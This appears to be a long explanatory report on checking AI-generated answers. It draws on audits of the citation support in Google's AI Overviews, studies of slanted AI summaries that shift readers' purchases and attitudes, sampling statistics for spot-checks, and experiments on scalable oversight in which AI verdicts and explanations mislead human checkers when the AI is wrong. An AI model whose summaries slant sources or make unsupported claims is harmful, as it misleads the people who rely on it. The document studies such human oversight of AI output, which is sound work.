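Google objected that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Errors in the answer key affect the accuracy figure more than the support figure, because checking a claim against a linked page doesn't require the key. Google prefers a smaller version of the test that Google has corrected, but Oumi replies that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on the two versions. The second complaint is stronger, because few people search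 for the obscure facts in SimpleQA, and the overviews that Xu and colleagues collected for trending queries had much better support.

Oumi also used a strict standard. Google's links often point to a fragment of a page, and Oumi checked claims against that fragment, the page's title and its address. A claim backed only by the next paragraph would count as unsupported. Oumi acknowledges that the overviews may draw on other parts of the page, or on sources that Google doesn't show. Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result, because it offers a platform for building models like the one that did the checking.

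### A third audit, with a test for missing content

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, tested AI Overviews in September 2026 on 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians specified what a good answer to each question should include and avoid. Of the statements that the researchers could check against a cited page, an estimated 56.7% were supported. Their grading program had put the share at 47.1%, but they corrected this figure because the program was stricter than human readers. A further fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. One unsupported statement was advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

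The physicians' lists also allowed a test similar to tracing, because each list shows what the answer should contain, whether or not the overview included it. The overviews earned 21.6% of the available points for completeness and 54.2% for accuracy. Missing content, rather than false statements, accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points. Vouching would have found none of the missing content. A low score doesn't necessarily mean an overview was dangerous, since the physicians wrote their lists for longer answers than Google gives.

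Checking against a specific list also catches errors that a general review misses. When the grading model checked only whether an overview contained factual errors, 93.4% passed, but 28% of those that passed contained a specific inaccurate or harmful claim that the physicians had warned against. The officer's list of things that would change the conclusion should be just as specific.

The three audits give very different figures for the share of claims with support:

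| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches | Hard factual questions | Health questions, many of them long |
| Date | March–April 2026 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Text checked | All pages the overview cites | The cited fragments | Pages cited for that statement |
| Claims supported | 89.0% | 67% | 56.7% |

Subject matter can't explain the gap. Health was the best category in the first audit, with 94.8% of claims supported, though only 74 of the overviews were about health. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder and their grading program stricter. The choice of which pages to check probably matters too. A claim that cites the wrong page passes if the checker accepts support from any page cited in the overview, but fails if the checker opens only the page cited for that claim. The first method measures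 whether any of the overview's sources support the claim, and the second measures whether a reader who clicks the link will find that support, so anyone who quotes a support rate should say which method they used.

### Why accuracy and support can move apart

A claim is accurate if it is true, and supported if the cited source backs it. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's statements were supported and how it scored on accuracy and completeness (the correlation was 0.01). Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations. On short, single questions there was a correlation, but it was only 0.06.

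A true claim can lack support because the model learned it in training. The system may also write the answer first and look for matching links afterwards, so the links don't show where the answer came from. Agnoli and colleagues suggest both explanations, and also that the web pages may have been out of date or in disagreement. They could not tell which explanation was right, because that would require comparing the model's answers with and without search.

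A claim can match its source and still be false if the source is wrong. The journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post about winning a made-up hot-dog-eating championship. A day later, Google named him as the top hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited his victory. Checking that claim against its source would have confirmed it.

The two measures can also cover different parts of the answer. Oumi judged accuracy only on the question asked, but required every claim in the overview to have support. An overview that adds four sentences of background to the right year therefore has many more chances to include an unsupported claim. For example, if each claim had an independent 89% chance of support, a five-claim answer would be fully supported 56% of the time and a 13-claim answer only 22%. If a system starts writing longer answers, fewer of them may be fully supported even if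 it gets no more facts wrong.

An unsupported claim is more worrying when the model is unlikely to have learned the answer in training. A model's training data may include the year Bob Marley's house became a museum, so its answer could be right even if its links are useless. (In the Oumi test, the answer was wrong. The overview gave 1987, but the museum opened in 1986, and the cited Wikipedia page listed both years.) But the delivery company's messages were almost certainly not in the training data of the model that searched its archive. If that model makes a claim about what a mechanic wrote and no message supports it, the claim is probably a misreading or an invention. The officer should therefore require support for claims about the archive, but can be less strict about a general remark on how brakes work.

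### Checking for slant

An answer can mislead even when its sources support every claim. The assistant could truthfully report that the workshop serviced van 12 twice in four weeks, that the mechanic recorded the work both times and that a manager thanked the team. Messages would support each claim, but the officer would think the workshop was careful and wouldn't learn that nobody could fix the brake.

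A slanted summary can change what people choose. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) tested this with reviews of products such as headsets and radios. The researchers recruited 70 people to read either original reviews or summaries by a language model, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* People who read the summaries said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the original reviews (Live Science, *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*). The paper's abstract says people were "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap is about 31 percentage points, a relative increase of 60%.

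In a reply to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues explain that the experiment used summaries in which the model had turned a neutral or negative review positive. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, reports that for each of the four models tested, about 4% of the summaries of Amazon reviews shifted that way. The most common shift was from positive to neutral. If 4% of summaries raise willingness to buy by 31 points, the average effect across all summaries is only a little over one point, and shifts in the other direction could cancel it, though the effect on a shopper who reads one of the 4% could still be large.

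In the published paper, models changed the sentiment of the text in 26.4% of cases overall, but some of these changes may be measurement error. GPT-4o-mini labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. In a trial on 500 reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of originals and, independently, 8% of summaries, up to about 15% of pairs could appear to change from labelling errors alone. The effect of these errors is probably smaller, because a review that is hard to label tends to have a summary that is hard to label in the same way. Still, three of the four models in the earlier version appeared to change the sentiment of only 14.5% to 16% of Amazon reviews, which is close to that 15% limit. One reviewer also pointed out that the paper has no human summaries for comparison, so it can't show whether people would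 do better.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on slant in search results, by a different team from the one that audited AI Overviews. The researchers showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and the others had one at the top or in the middle that stressed either benefits or harms. The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

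People's attitudes moved towards the summary they saw, whether it focused on harms or benefits, by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with people who saw none. Harm-focused summaries also changed what people said they intended to do and which policies they supported. Benefit-focused summaries had smaller effects on these outcomes that weren't statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of summary wasn't significant either. A summary at the top of the page moved attitudes slightly more than one in the middle.

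A summary of a debated health practice could list only its benefits or only its harms and still have a source for every sentence. Vouching wouldn't reveal the slant, but tracing might, because the checker would keep finding source material on the other side that the summary omits.

The methods of Alessa and colleagues suggest two further checks. One is to have one person judge which way the sources lean and another judge which way the answer leans, each without seeing the other text, and then compare their verdicts. The other is to see which parts of the sources the answer draws on. The researchers split each text into thirds and measured how similar the summary was to each third. In about 10% of cases, the summary was noticeably closer to the beginning than to the middle. In a long email thread, a summary that favors the beginning could include the first positive report of a repair and omit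 the later complaint that it hadn't worked.

### How many claims to check

Checking every claim is realistic for a six-claim report but not for one with 200 claims, or for a month of an assistant's output. The checker can instead draw claims at random. If a share *q* of claims is unsupported, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 11% of claims are unsupported, as Xu and colleagues found, checking 10 claims gives about a 69% chance of finding at least one, and checking 26 gives about a 95% chance. Contradicted claims are rarer, at 2.7%, so finding one takes more checks.

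If all *n* checks pass, the same formula gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate. The bound is the rate *q* at which all *n* checks would pass only 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05. The solution is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is slightly too high for small samples. For 10 checks, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

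| Random checks | Chance of finding an error if 11% are wrong | Chance if 2.7% are wrong | Upper bound if every check passes (3/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 24% | 30% |
| 26 | 95% | 51% | 11.5% |
| 60 | 99.9% | 81% | 5% |
| 300 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 1% |

Finding no errors in ten checked claims is weak evidence of accuracy, because an assistant that gets 11% of its claims wrong would produce that result about 31% of the time. But ten checks are often enough to show that something is wrong, so a small sample is a useful quick screen before a larger one.

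These figures assume that the checker spots every unsupported claim in the sample. If an officer notices only half of them, ten checks have about a 43% chance of finding one, and the upper bound doubles to 6/n. The figures also assume that the claims are chosen at random, not taken from the start of the report or picked because they look suspicious. Suspicious claims are worth checking, but they can't be used to estimate the overall error rate.

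### When errors cluster or some claims matter more

Errors tend to cluster. One misread message can spoil several claims, and a bad search can spoil a whole answer. In the AI Overviews audit, 41.9% of overviews had no unsupported claims, and 205 of the 7,491 had support for fewer than half their claims. If each overview had 13 claims and errors were independent, those figures would be about 22% and only one or two overviews. Differences in length account for part of the gap, but clustering probably explains much of it.

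Clustering makes it inefficient to take the whole sample from one answer. Thirteen claims drawn at random from across the audit would include an unsupported one 78% of the time. Checking every claim in a single overview, which takes about the same work, would find one only 58% of the time. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size:

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of claims checked in each answer, and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike claims in the same answer are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). If the officer checks 10 claims in each of 10 answers and *ρ* is 0.2, the 100 checks are equivalent to only about 36 independent ones. If all of them pass, the upper bound is about 8% rather than 3%. Checking two claims in each of 50 answers would be equivalent to about 83 independent checks, although opening more answers takes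 longer.

When groups of claims differ from each other, the checker can use a stratified sample, which means sorting the claims into groups, called strata, and sampling each one separately. Sorting by topic ensures that an assistant's weak subjects are represented. Sorting by the grade that a program has given makes it possible to test rare grades. When Xu and colleagues tested their grading program, they had people recheck 20 claims with each of the five grades. A plain random sample of 100 would have included only one or two ambiguous claims and about three incorrect ones. But sampling the grades equally left only 20 checks for the "clear" grade, which accounts for most of the claims. One of those 20 grades was too generous, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%. The audit's 11.0% could therefore be too low as well as too high.

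Dividing claims into strata also helps when some mistakes would do more harm than others. Suppose the assistant writes the officer a 200-claim report in which 20 claims concern who knew about the brakes and when, and the other 180 are background. Three of the 20 are wrong. A random sample of 56 claims would miss all three 37% of the time. With the same effort, the officer could check all 20 important claims and a random 36 of the rest.

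To estimate the overall error rate from such a sample, the officer has to weight each group's error rate by the group's share of the report. If 3 of the 20 important claims are wrong (15%) and 1 of the 36 background claims is (2.8%), the estimate is 4.0% (0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 2.8%). Dividing 4 errors by 56 checks would give 7.1%, because important claims are heavily overrepresented in the sample. The 4.0% is useful for comparing this assistant with another, but it shouldn't reassure an officer who is about to sign a statement, because three of the four errors are in claims that the statement relies on.

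## Choosing between documents, passages, explanations and verdicts

An assistant can show a checker a whole document, a few passages, an explanation in the model's own words, or the model's verdict on whether a claim is right or wrong. This choice affects how many errors the checker catches. Several experiments have measured this catch rate, which is one of the inputs to the expected-loss formula.

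### Ten ways to show a fact-check

*Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, compared ten displays. Its subject was scalable oversight (DeepMind calls it "amplified oversight"), meaning methods that let people supervise AI whose work they couldn't judge unaided. The task was to fact-check 1,918 sentences from answers Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters had already judged each sentence, and the study treated their majority view as the truth.

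The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to do the same job. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out verbatim quotes, explains what the quotes imply for each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as the confidence score.

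The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, working without its help, were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority view of the five or six people who rated each sentence raised this to 80.6% (84.7% in the paper's appendix). But the AI did worse than the majority view when its own runs disagreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority view was right 71.3% of the time.

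The next experiment tested which parts of the AI's work would help people with those 280 sentences. The researchers divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group had no help. Another saw the AI's search queries and results, and a third saw those results plus the quotes it had selected. Six groups saw mixtures of explanation, verdict and confidence score. The last group saw two complete fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. Everyone who had help also saw warnings that the help could be misleading.

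| What raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, explanation and verdict | 86% | About 45% (derived) | 69.8% |

Search results with quotes were the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the explanation and verdict helped even more when the AI was right, but badly misled people when it was wrong, leaving their accuracy at 45%, which is worse than guessing. The 45% in the table is calculated from the group's other two scores.

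When the AI was wrong, showing an explanation and a verdict together lowered accuracy the most. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also lowered it significantly. A verdict alone and an explanation without a verdict did not lower it significantly, though at least one of them came close.

Search results without the selected quotes made almost no difference (68.7%). The AI was therefore useful for picking out the few sentences that mattered, which left the judgment to the rater. The paired fact-checks did worst, at 64.9%, although the difference from no help wasn't significant. That display had twice as much text as the next longest, and people may have ignored it.

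The evidence that explanations with verdicts cause overreliance is stronger than the evidence that quotes help. The researchers compared nine displays with the same unassisted group. Even if none of the nine had any effect, there would be nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one result as strong as the one for quotes. Quotes significantly outperformed only two of the other assisted displays. The groups were too small to rule out that quotes do a few points of harm when the AI is wrong.

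Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% right, but those who saw the explanation and verdict still followed the AI when it was wrong. Raters took longer with any of the displays than without help, and longest with search results alone.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

Because people beat the AI on the sentences it was unsure about, the researchers could combine the two. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority view otherwise. This is called confidence-based routing. The AI was right on about 92% of the 1,638 sentences it kept, so overall accuracy was:

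(1,638 × 92% + 280 × 71.3%) ÷ 1,918 ≈ 89%

The combined system was 89.3% accurate, which beat both the AI alone and people alone. In a further round, 264 people checked the doubtful sentences using search results and quotes. Their majority view was right 84.5% of the time, which raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%.

Routing works only if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy and people don't make all the same mistakes. Both held here, but the gain may be smaller elsewhere. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so it probably suits those sentences better than new ones. Some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may also come from practice, because people who had taken part before could join the last round. Quotes improved individual ratings by 6 points in the side-by-side comparison, while the majority view improved by 13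 points between the two rounds.

A more basic limit is that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. From the reported percentages, the AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences. About 111 of these were among the 280 that went to people, and the other 125 or so went unchecked. So even perfect human checkers would have raised the system's accuracy only to about 93.5%. An organisation that uses routing should also send people a random sample of the confident answers. Otherwise it can't tell how many of these mistakes it is accepting.

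Later work on routing is less encouraging. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested 260 configurations and found that routing achieved little of the possible improvement on average. One reason is that a model's stated confidence does not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet's confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time and Gemini's 68%, compared with 50% by chance.

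How a system hands over a case can also do harm. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who were told a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model. They may have read the abstention as a sign there was little to find. The officer could make the same mistake with a message marked "unable to classify".

### When quotes stopped helping

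Jain and colleagues later repeated the comparison with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. The accuracy of raters working unaided rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on all the sentences and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 doubtful ones.

For these raters, search results and quotes no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, which added the explanation, verdict and confidence score, reduced accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Routing still helped, and the combined system's accuracy was 90.3% with unaided people, 90.5% with quotes and 88.9% with the fullest display.

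A likely explanation is that practised raters could find good quotes themselves but were still open to persuasion. Weaker raters may also have dropped out of the pool, which would raise the average without anyone improving. In either case, a display that helps new staff may hinder them a year later. An organisation can test this by occasionally having some checkers work without the AI's help and comparing the results.

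### The whole document, three passages or an explanation

DeepMind's raters could search the web, but Irons and colleagues, at the Australian research agency CSIRO, tested checkers who had only what the tool gave them. They asked 162 people in the US to judge answers that a model had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers about details such as where a study took place or what it found, and on average 30% of the answers were wrong.

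One group could open the full article as a searchable PDF. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the last saw only a language model's explanation. The last two rows of the table are derived from the published averages, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
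| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (derived) | About 74% | About 81% | About 41% |
| Right answers accepted (derived) | About 91% | About 84% | About 98% |

Overall accuracy hardly differed, and the differences weren't statistically significant, but people made very different mistakes depending on what they saw. Those given an explanation accepted nearly every answer, whether right or wrong. Those given passages were more suspicious and rejected about one right answer in six.

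To derive the last two rows, let *a* be the share of right answers accepted and *c* the share of wrong answers caught. Then:

Accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3c

Acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − c)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives c = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) ÷ 0.6. For passages, c is (0.831 − 0.647 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 81%. Adding the equations gives a = (accuracy + acceptance − 0.3) ÷ 1.4, or about 84% for passages.

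Irons and colleagues confirm from the individual responses that people with explanations caught significantly fewer errors than either other group. They don't report a test comparing passages with the full article on this measure, so the gap between 81% and 74% may be due to chance.

All three groups were about equally confident in their judgments, even though the explanation group did worse. The explanation group also gave the AI that had produced the answers a higher trust rating, 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 from the passage group and 4.1 from the full-article group.

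The format mattered most for complex answers. For simple ones, such as a location, it made no significant difference to accuracy. For answers that combined several points, such as a list of threats to a species, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with an explanation. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People with explanations accepted more of these answers than people with the full article did, and people with passages accepted fewer.

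Three paragraphs may not mention every threat in a list, and people seem to reject what they can't confirm. The officer would have the same difficulty. One log entry can confirm that the workshop serviced van 12 on 9 January, but the officer would need the whole repair history to confirm that the workshop dealt properly with the van's brakes. For claims like the second, the assistant should make the full documents available alongside the passages.

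These catch rates may be higher than they would be in real work. The model's original answers were all correct, so the researchers had to ask it for plausible wrong ones. Some of these were far from the truth, such as one that placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. An assistant's natural errors are often subtler, such as mistaking a failed repair for a routine service.

### How much a missed error has to cost

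Whether passages are better than explanations depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Of 100 answers like those in the CSIRO study, 30 would be wrong. People given explanations would miss about 18 of the wrong answers and reject about one right answer, while people given passages would miss about 6 and reject about 11 right answers. Passages would therefore prevent about 12 missed errors but lead people to reject about 10 more right answers. They are the better choice if missing an error does more than about 0.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right answer.

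Most assistants are wrong much less than 30% of the time. If *p* is the share of answers that are wrong, the break-even cost ratio is:

((1 − p) ÷ p) × (extra right answers accepted with explanations ÷ extra errors caught with passages)

The second fraction is about 0.14 ÷ 0.40. If only 5% of answers are wrong and the rates hold, passages are worthwhile only if a missed error costs at least 6.6 times as much as a wrongly rejected answer. If the officer's "no" has a 10% chance of being wrong, as assumed earlier, the ratio is about 3.1. If a day of needless interviews costs $500, passages are better when wrongly accepting the "no" would cost more than about $1,560. Passages also take 7.6 seconds longer per answer, which is too little to change the result.

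The catch rates may not hold, because people who rarely see an error may stop looking for one. If this halved the catch rate for both formats, the break-even ratio at 5% would double to about 13.

The full article falls between explanations and passages on both kinds of mistake, so it does the least harm when the severity of a missed error relative to a wrong rejection is in a middle range. With 5% of answers wrong, that range runs from about 4 times as bad, below which explanations are better, to about 18 times as bad, above which passages are better. The upper figure is very uncertain because it depends on the gap between 81% and 74%. The articles were also short enough to search for a location in less than a minute, and reading a thousand-page contract would take much longer.

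### The same pattern in an earlier experiment

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had already seen this trade-off in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them false, that other people had written to fool fact-checkers. Some saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and others saw an explanation by ChatGPT that included its verdict. ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly.

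People judged claims correctly 73% of the time with the paragraphs, 74% with the explanation and 59% with neither. They were faster with explanations, taking 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53 minutes with paragraphs. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for the paragraphs and 49% for no help on the same claims.

Showing people both the paragraphs and the explanation didn't combine the strengths of each. People took 2.7 minutes, slightly longer than with the paragraphs alone, and were right 43% of the time when the explanation was wrong. A separate group saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. This raised accuracy to 56% when the ordinary explanation was wrong but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the ordinary explanation was right. ChatGPT could write a convincing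 case for the wrong side, so people had to choose between two convincing explanations.

The paragraphs were useful only if they contained the answer. In Si and colleagues' test set, the search found all the sentences needed to judge a claim 81.5% of the time. When it didn't, people who were given the paragraphs were much less accurate.

Together, the three experiments show how often an AI has to be wrong before people judge correctly more often with passages than with explanations. The last column is derived and gives both kinds of mistake equal weight.

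| | Correct with passages (AI right / AI wrong) | Correct with an explanation (AI right / AI wrong) | Passages are better if the AI is wrong more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 79% / 64% | 86% / about 45% | 26% of the time |
| Irons and colleagues | About 84% / about 81% | About 98% / about 41% | 26% of the time |
| Si and colleagues | 79% / 54% | 87% / 35% | 30% of the time |

The close agreement is partly luck, because the tasks differed and several of the inputs are rough. For example, the DeepMind group that saw explanations also saw the quotes. But the crossover point does explain why quotes won in the DeepMind study. Routing had left people with sentences on which the AI was wrong about 40% of the time, well above that point.

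The table also supports the case for explanations. Current models make far fewer mistakes than ChatGPT did in 2023, and an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time should give explanations if missing an error is as bad as rejecting a correct answer. At that error rate, the three studies imply that passages are better only if missing an error is at least 6.6 to 8 times as bad. That is easily true of a signed statement to a regulator, but not of most everyday questions.

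### An experiment in which explanations did no harm

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found a different result. In the study, 208 people each saw eight claims, along with an AI's verdict and a score for how certain it was. Everyone could also open two evidence documents in the same window. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw neither. The AI was wrong about half the claims.

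| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the certainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's prediction when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the AI's prediction when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |

The differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one, so explaining the verdict may do a little harm. But the 4-point gap is much smaller than the one in the CSIRO study, where people missed about 59% of errors with explanations and 19% with passages.

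The results may differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. In the CSIRO study, explanations replaced the evidence. Warren and colleagues added explanations to evidence that everybody already had, so their result doesn't show that an explanation can replace a document. Their comparison group also saw a verdict with a certainty score, a combination that caused overreliance in the DeepMind study. If the verdict and score had already swayed people, adding an explanation might have had little further effect. The experiment had no group that saw only the documents, so it can't show whether this happened.

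The task was different too. In trial runs, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true or false, but people concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers therefore had them choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. Someone with a vague doubt could choose more research without having to do it or say that the AI was wrong. That makes it easier to turn down any prediction, good or bad, and people turned down about 27% of the correct ones. They may be less cautious when they would actually have to spend an afternoon on the research.

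The wording of the explanations probably mattered too. The explanations in the Warren study quoted from the numbered documents and linked each quote to the verdict or the certainty score, so readers could compare the explanation with its source. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

In the CSIRO study, Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify every answer but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. People therefore took a one-sided argument for an independent check. An accurate label, such as "the case for this answer", might have made them more careful. The misleading description can't be the whole reason for overreliance, though, because Si and colleagues still found it when they asked ChatGPT a neutral question.

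Easy access to the evidence may also have protected people. Almost everyone in the Warren study opened at least one document, which took only a click in the same window. The explanation groups at CSIRO and in the Si study had no source to open. But access alone isn't enough. The DeepMind raters had the quotes on the same screen as the explanation and verdict, and wrong verdicts still misled them.

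Some explanations are also easier to check than others. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave people logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its mistakes and had an overall accuracy of 48.5%. Those who also saw its explanation corrected 47.5% of its mistakes and had an overall accuracy of 72.5%.

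An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an explanation, so the reader can follow the argument and find the step that fails. On visual puzzles, where shapes are hard to describe in words, Cohen and colleagues found that explanations brought no improvement over the answer alone. Each group had only 20 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The officer can't check an explanation of the company's messages without seeing the messages, whereas an LSAT argument can be checked from its own text. The assistant could make its explanation checkable by quoting the mechanic's words next to the interpretation: "The note says 'still soft'. I took this to describe a routine service." An officer might well disagree with that interpretation.

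### What these studies can't show about experts

Nearly all the participants in these comparisons were members of the public, recruited online and paid. They had no stake in the answer and usually knew little about the subject. The CSIRO task took an average of 17 minutes. Professional checkers know more, care more about the result and may do the same job for years, so their catch rates could be higher or lower than those above.

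A fleet engineer's knowledge should help them catch more errors when shown passages. But showing passages might not help if the engineer would have found them anyway, as seems to have happened with DeepMind's practised raters. Those raters still did worse with the fullest display, so practice didn't protect them from being misled by a wrong verdict.

Raw evidence can also mislead experts if it seems to support a wrong answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with passages from its sources. The physicians rated whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

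In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the passages supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and the physicians didn't reliably notice when this happened.

These numbers are small, and they don't prove that the passages changed anyone's mind. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those already persuaded by it may have rated them generously. No group saw the answer without passages. Because the passages always came with an answer, the result doesn't count against DeepMind's best display, which had no verdict.

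An organisation that relies on experts can measure how often they catch its assistant's mistakes. It could collect real mistakes the assistant has made, mix them with correct answers, and have its engineers check some with passages and others with explanations. With 20 mistakes in each format, it would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap as large as 81% versus 41%. Detecting a gap of 81% versus 74% would take several hundred mistakes in each format.

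## Presenting evidence so that people read it

Most of the experiments on passages and explanations showed the evidence on the screen or one click away in the same window. Ordinary products put it behind a link, and people seldom open links, so even well-chosen evidence can go unread if the layout is poor.

### How often people open the sources

The best-known measurement is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which used the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to those pages and an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

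The 1% is approximate. Pew had no record of the pages people saw, so it ran each search again in April, when Google may have written a different summary. It counted clicks on only the first three links in each summary, which makes the figure too low if people used later ones. If a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew credited every click on it to the summary, which makes the figure too high. But even if the true figure were several times 1%, it would still mean that few people check the links.

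The gap between 8% and 15% is harder to interpret because Google shows summaries mainly for questions, and people may need fewer clicks to answer a question whether or not they see a summary. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the US to install a browser extension. For 374 of them, the extension silently removed AI Overviews from Google's results, and for 396 it changed nothing. (The rest got Google's conversational AI Mode.) When a search triggered an overview, people who could see it made an average of 0.38 clicks to outside websites, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension removed it. With the overview, 72% of these searches led to no outside click, compared with 54% without it. On other searches the two groups behaved alike.

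This experiment counted clicks to outside websites from anywhere on the results page. People who had no overview clicked more, which shows that a summary causes people to see fewer of the original pages, and so less of what the summary left out. The result doesn't show how often people verify an overview, because the extra clicks came from people who had none to check.

In a UK survey by Ipsos, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode. The survey comes from a publishers' trade body, which has an interest in showing that AI reduces its members' traffic. It also counts people, while Pew counted visits, and someone who clicks only occasionally could truthfully say yes. Still,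 the gap between 34% and Pew's 1% is a good reason not to rely on asking users whether they read the sources.

The survey also found that about a third of users saw no need to click on a source they completely trusted, and about the same proportion saw no need to click on one they completely distrusted. An officer who thinks highly of the workshop may see "Workshop log" beside a claim and feel that the name is enough.

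### Whether links inform people or only reassure them

A link can change what people believe even if they don't open it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people. Each person answered eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They saw an AI's answer to each question, which was wrong half the time. Some of the AI's answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. The "difference" column is derived. A higher number means that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

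| The AI's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference (points) | Confidence when it was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 | 5.61 |

The first row is negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the AI's wrong answers tended to look more plausible than its right ones. Adding sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. If sources merely reassured people, agreement should have gone up for both, as it did with explanations.

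But people clicked on a source in only 25.8% of the cases where they could. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked, while 45 clicked every time. Those 45 accounted for more than half of the cases with a click.

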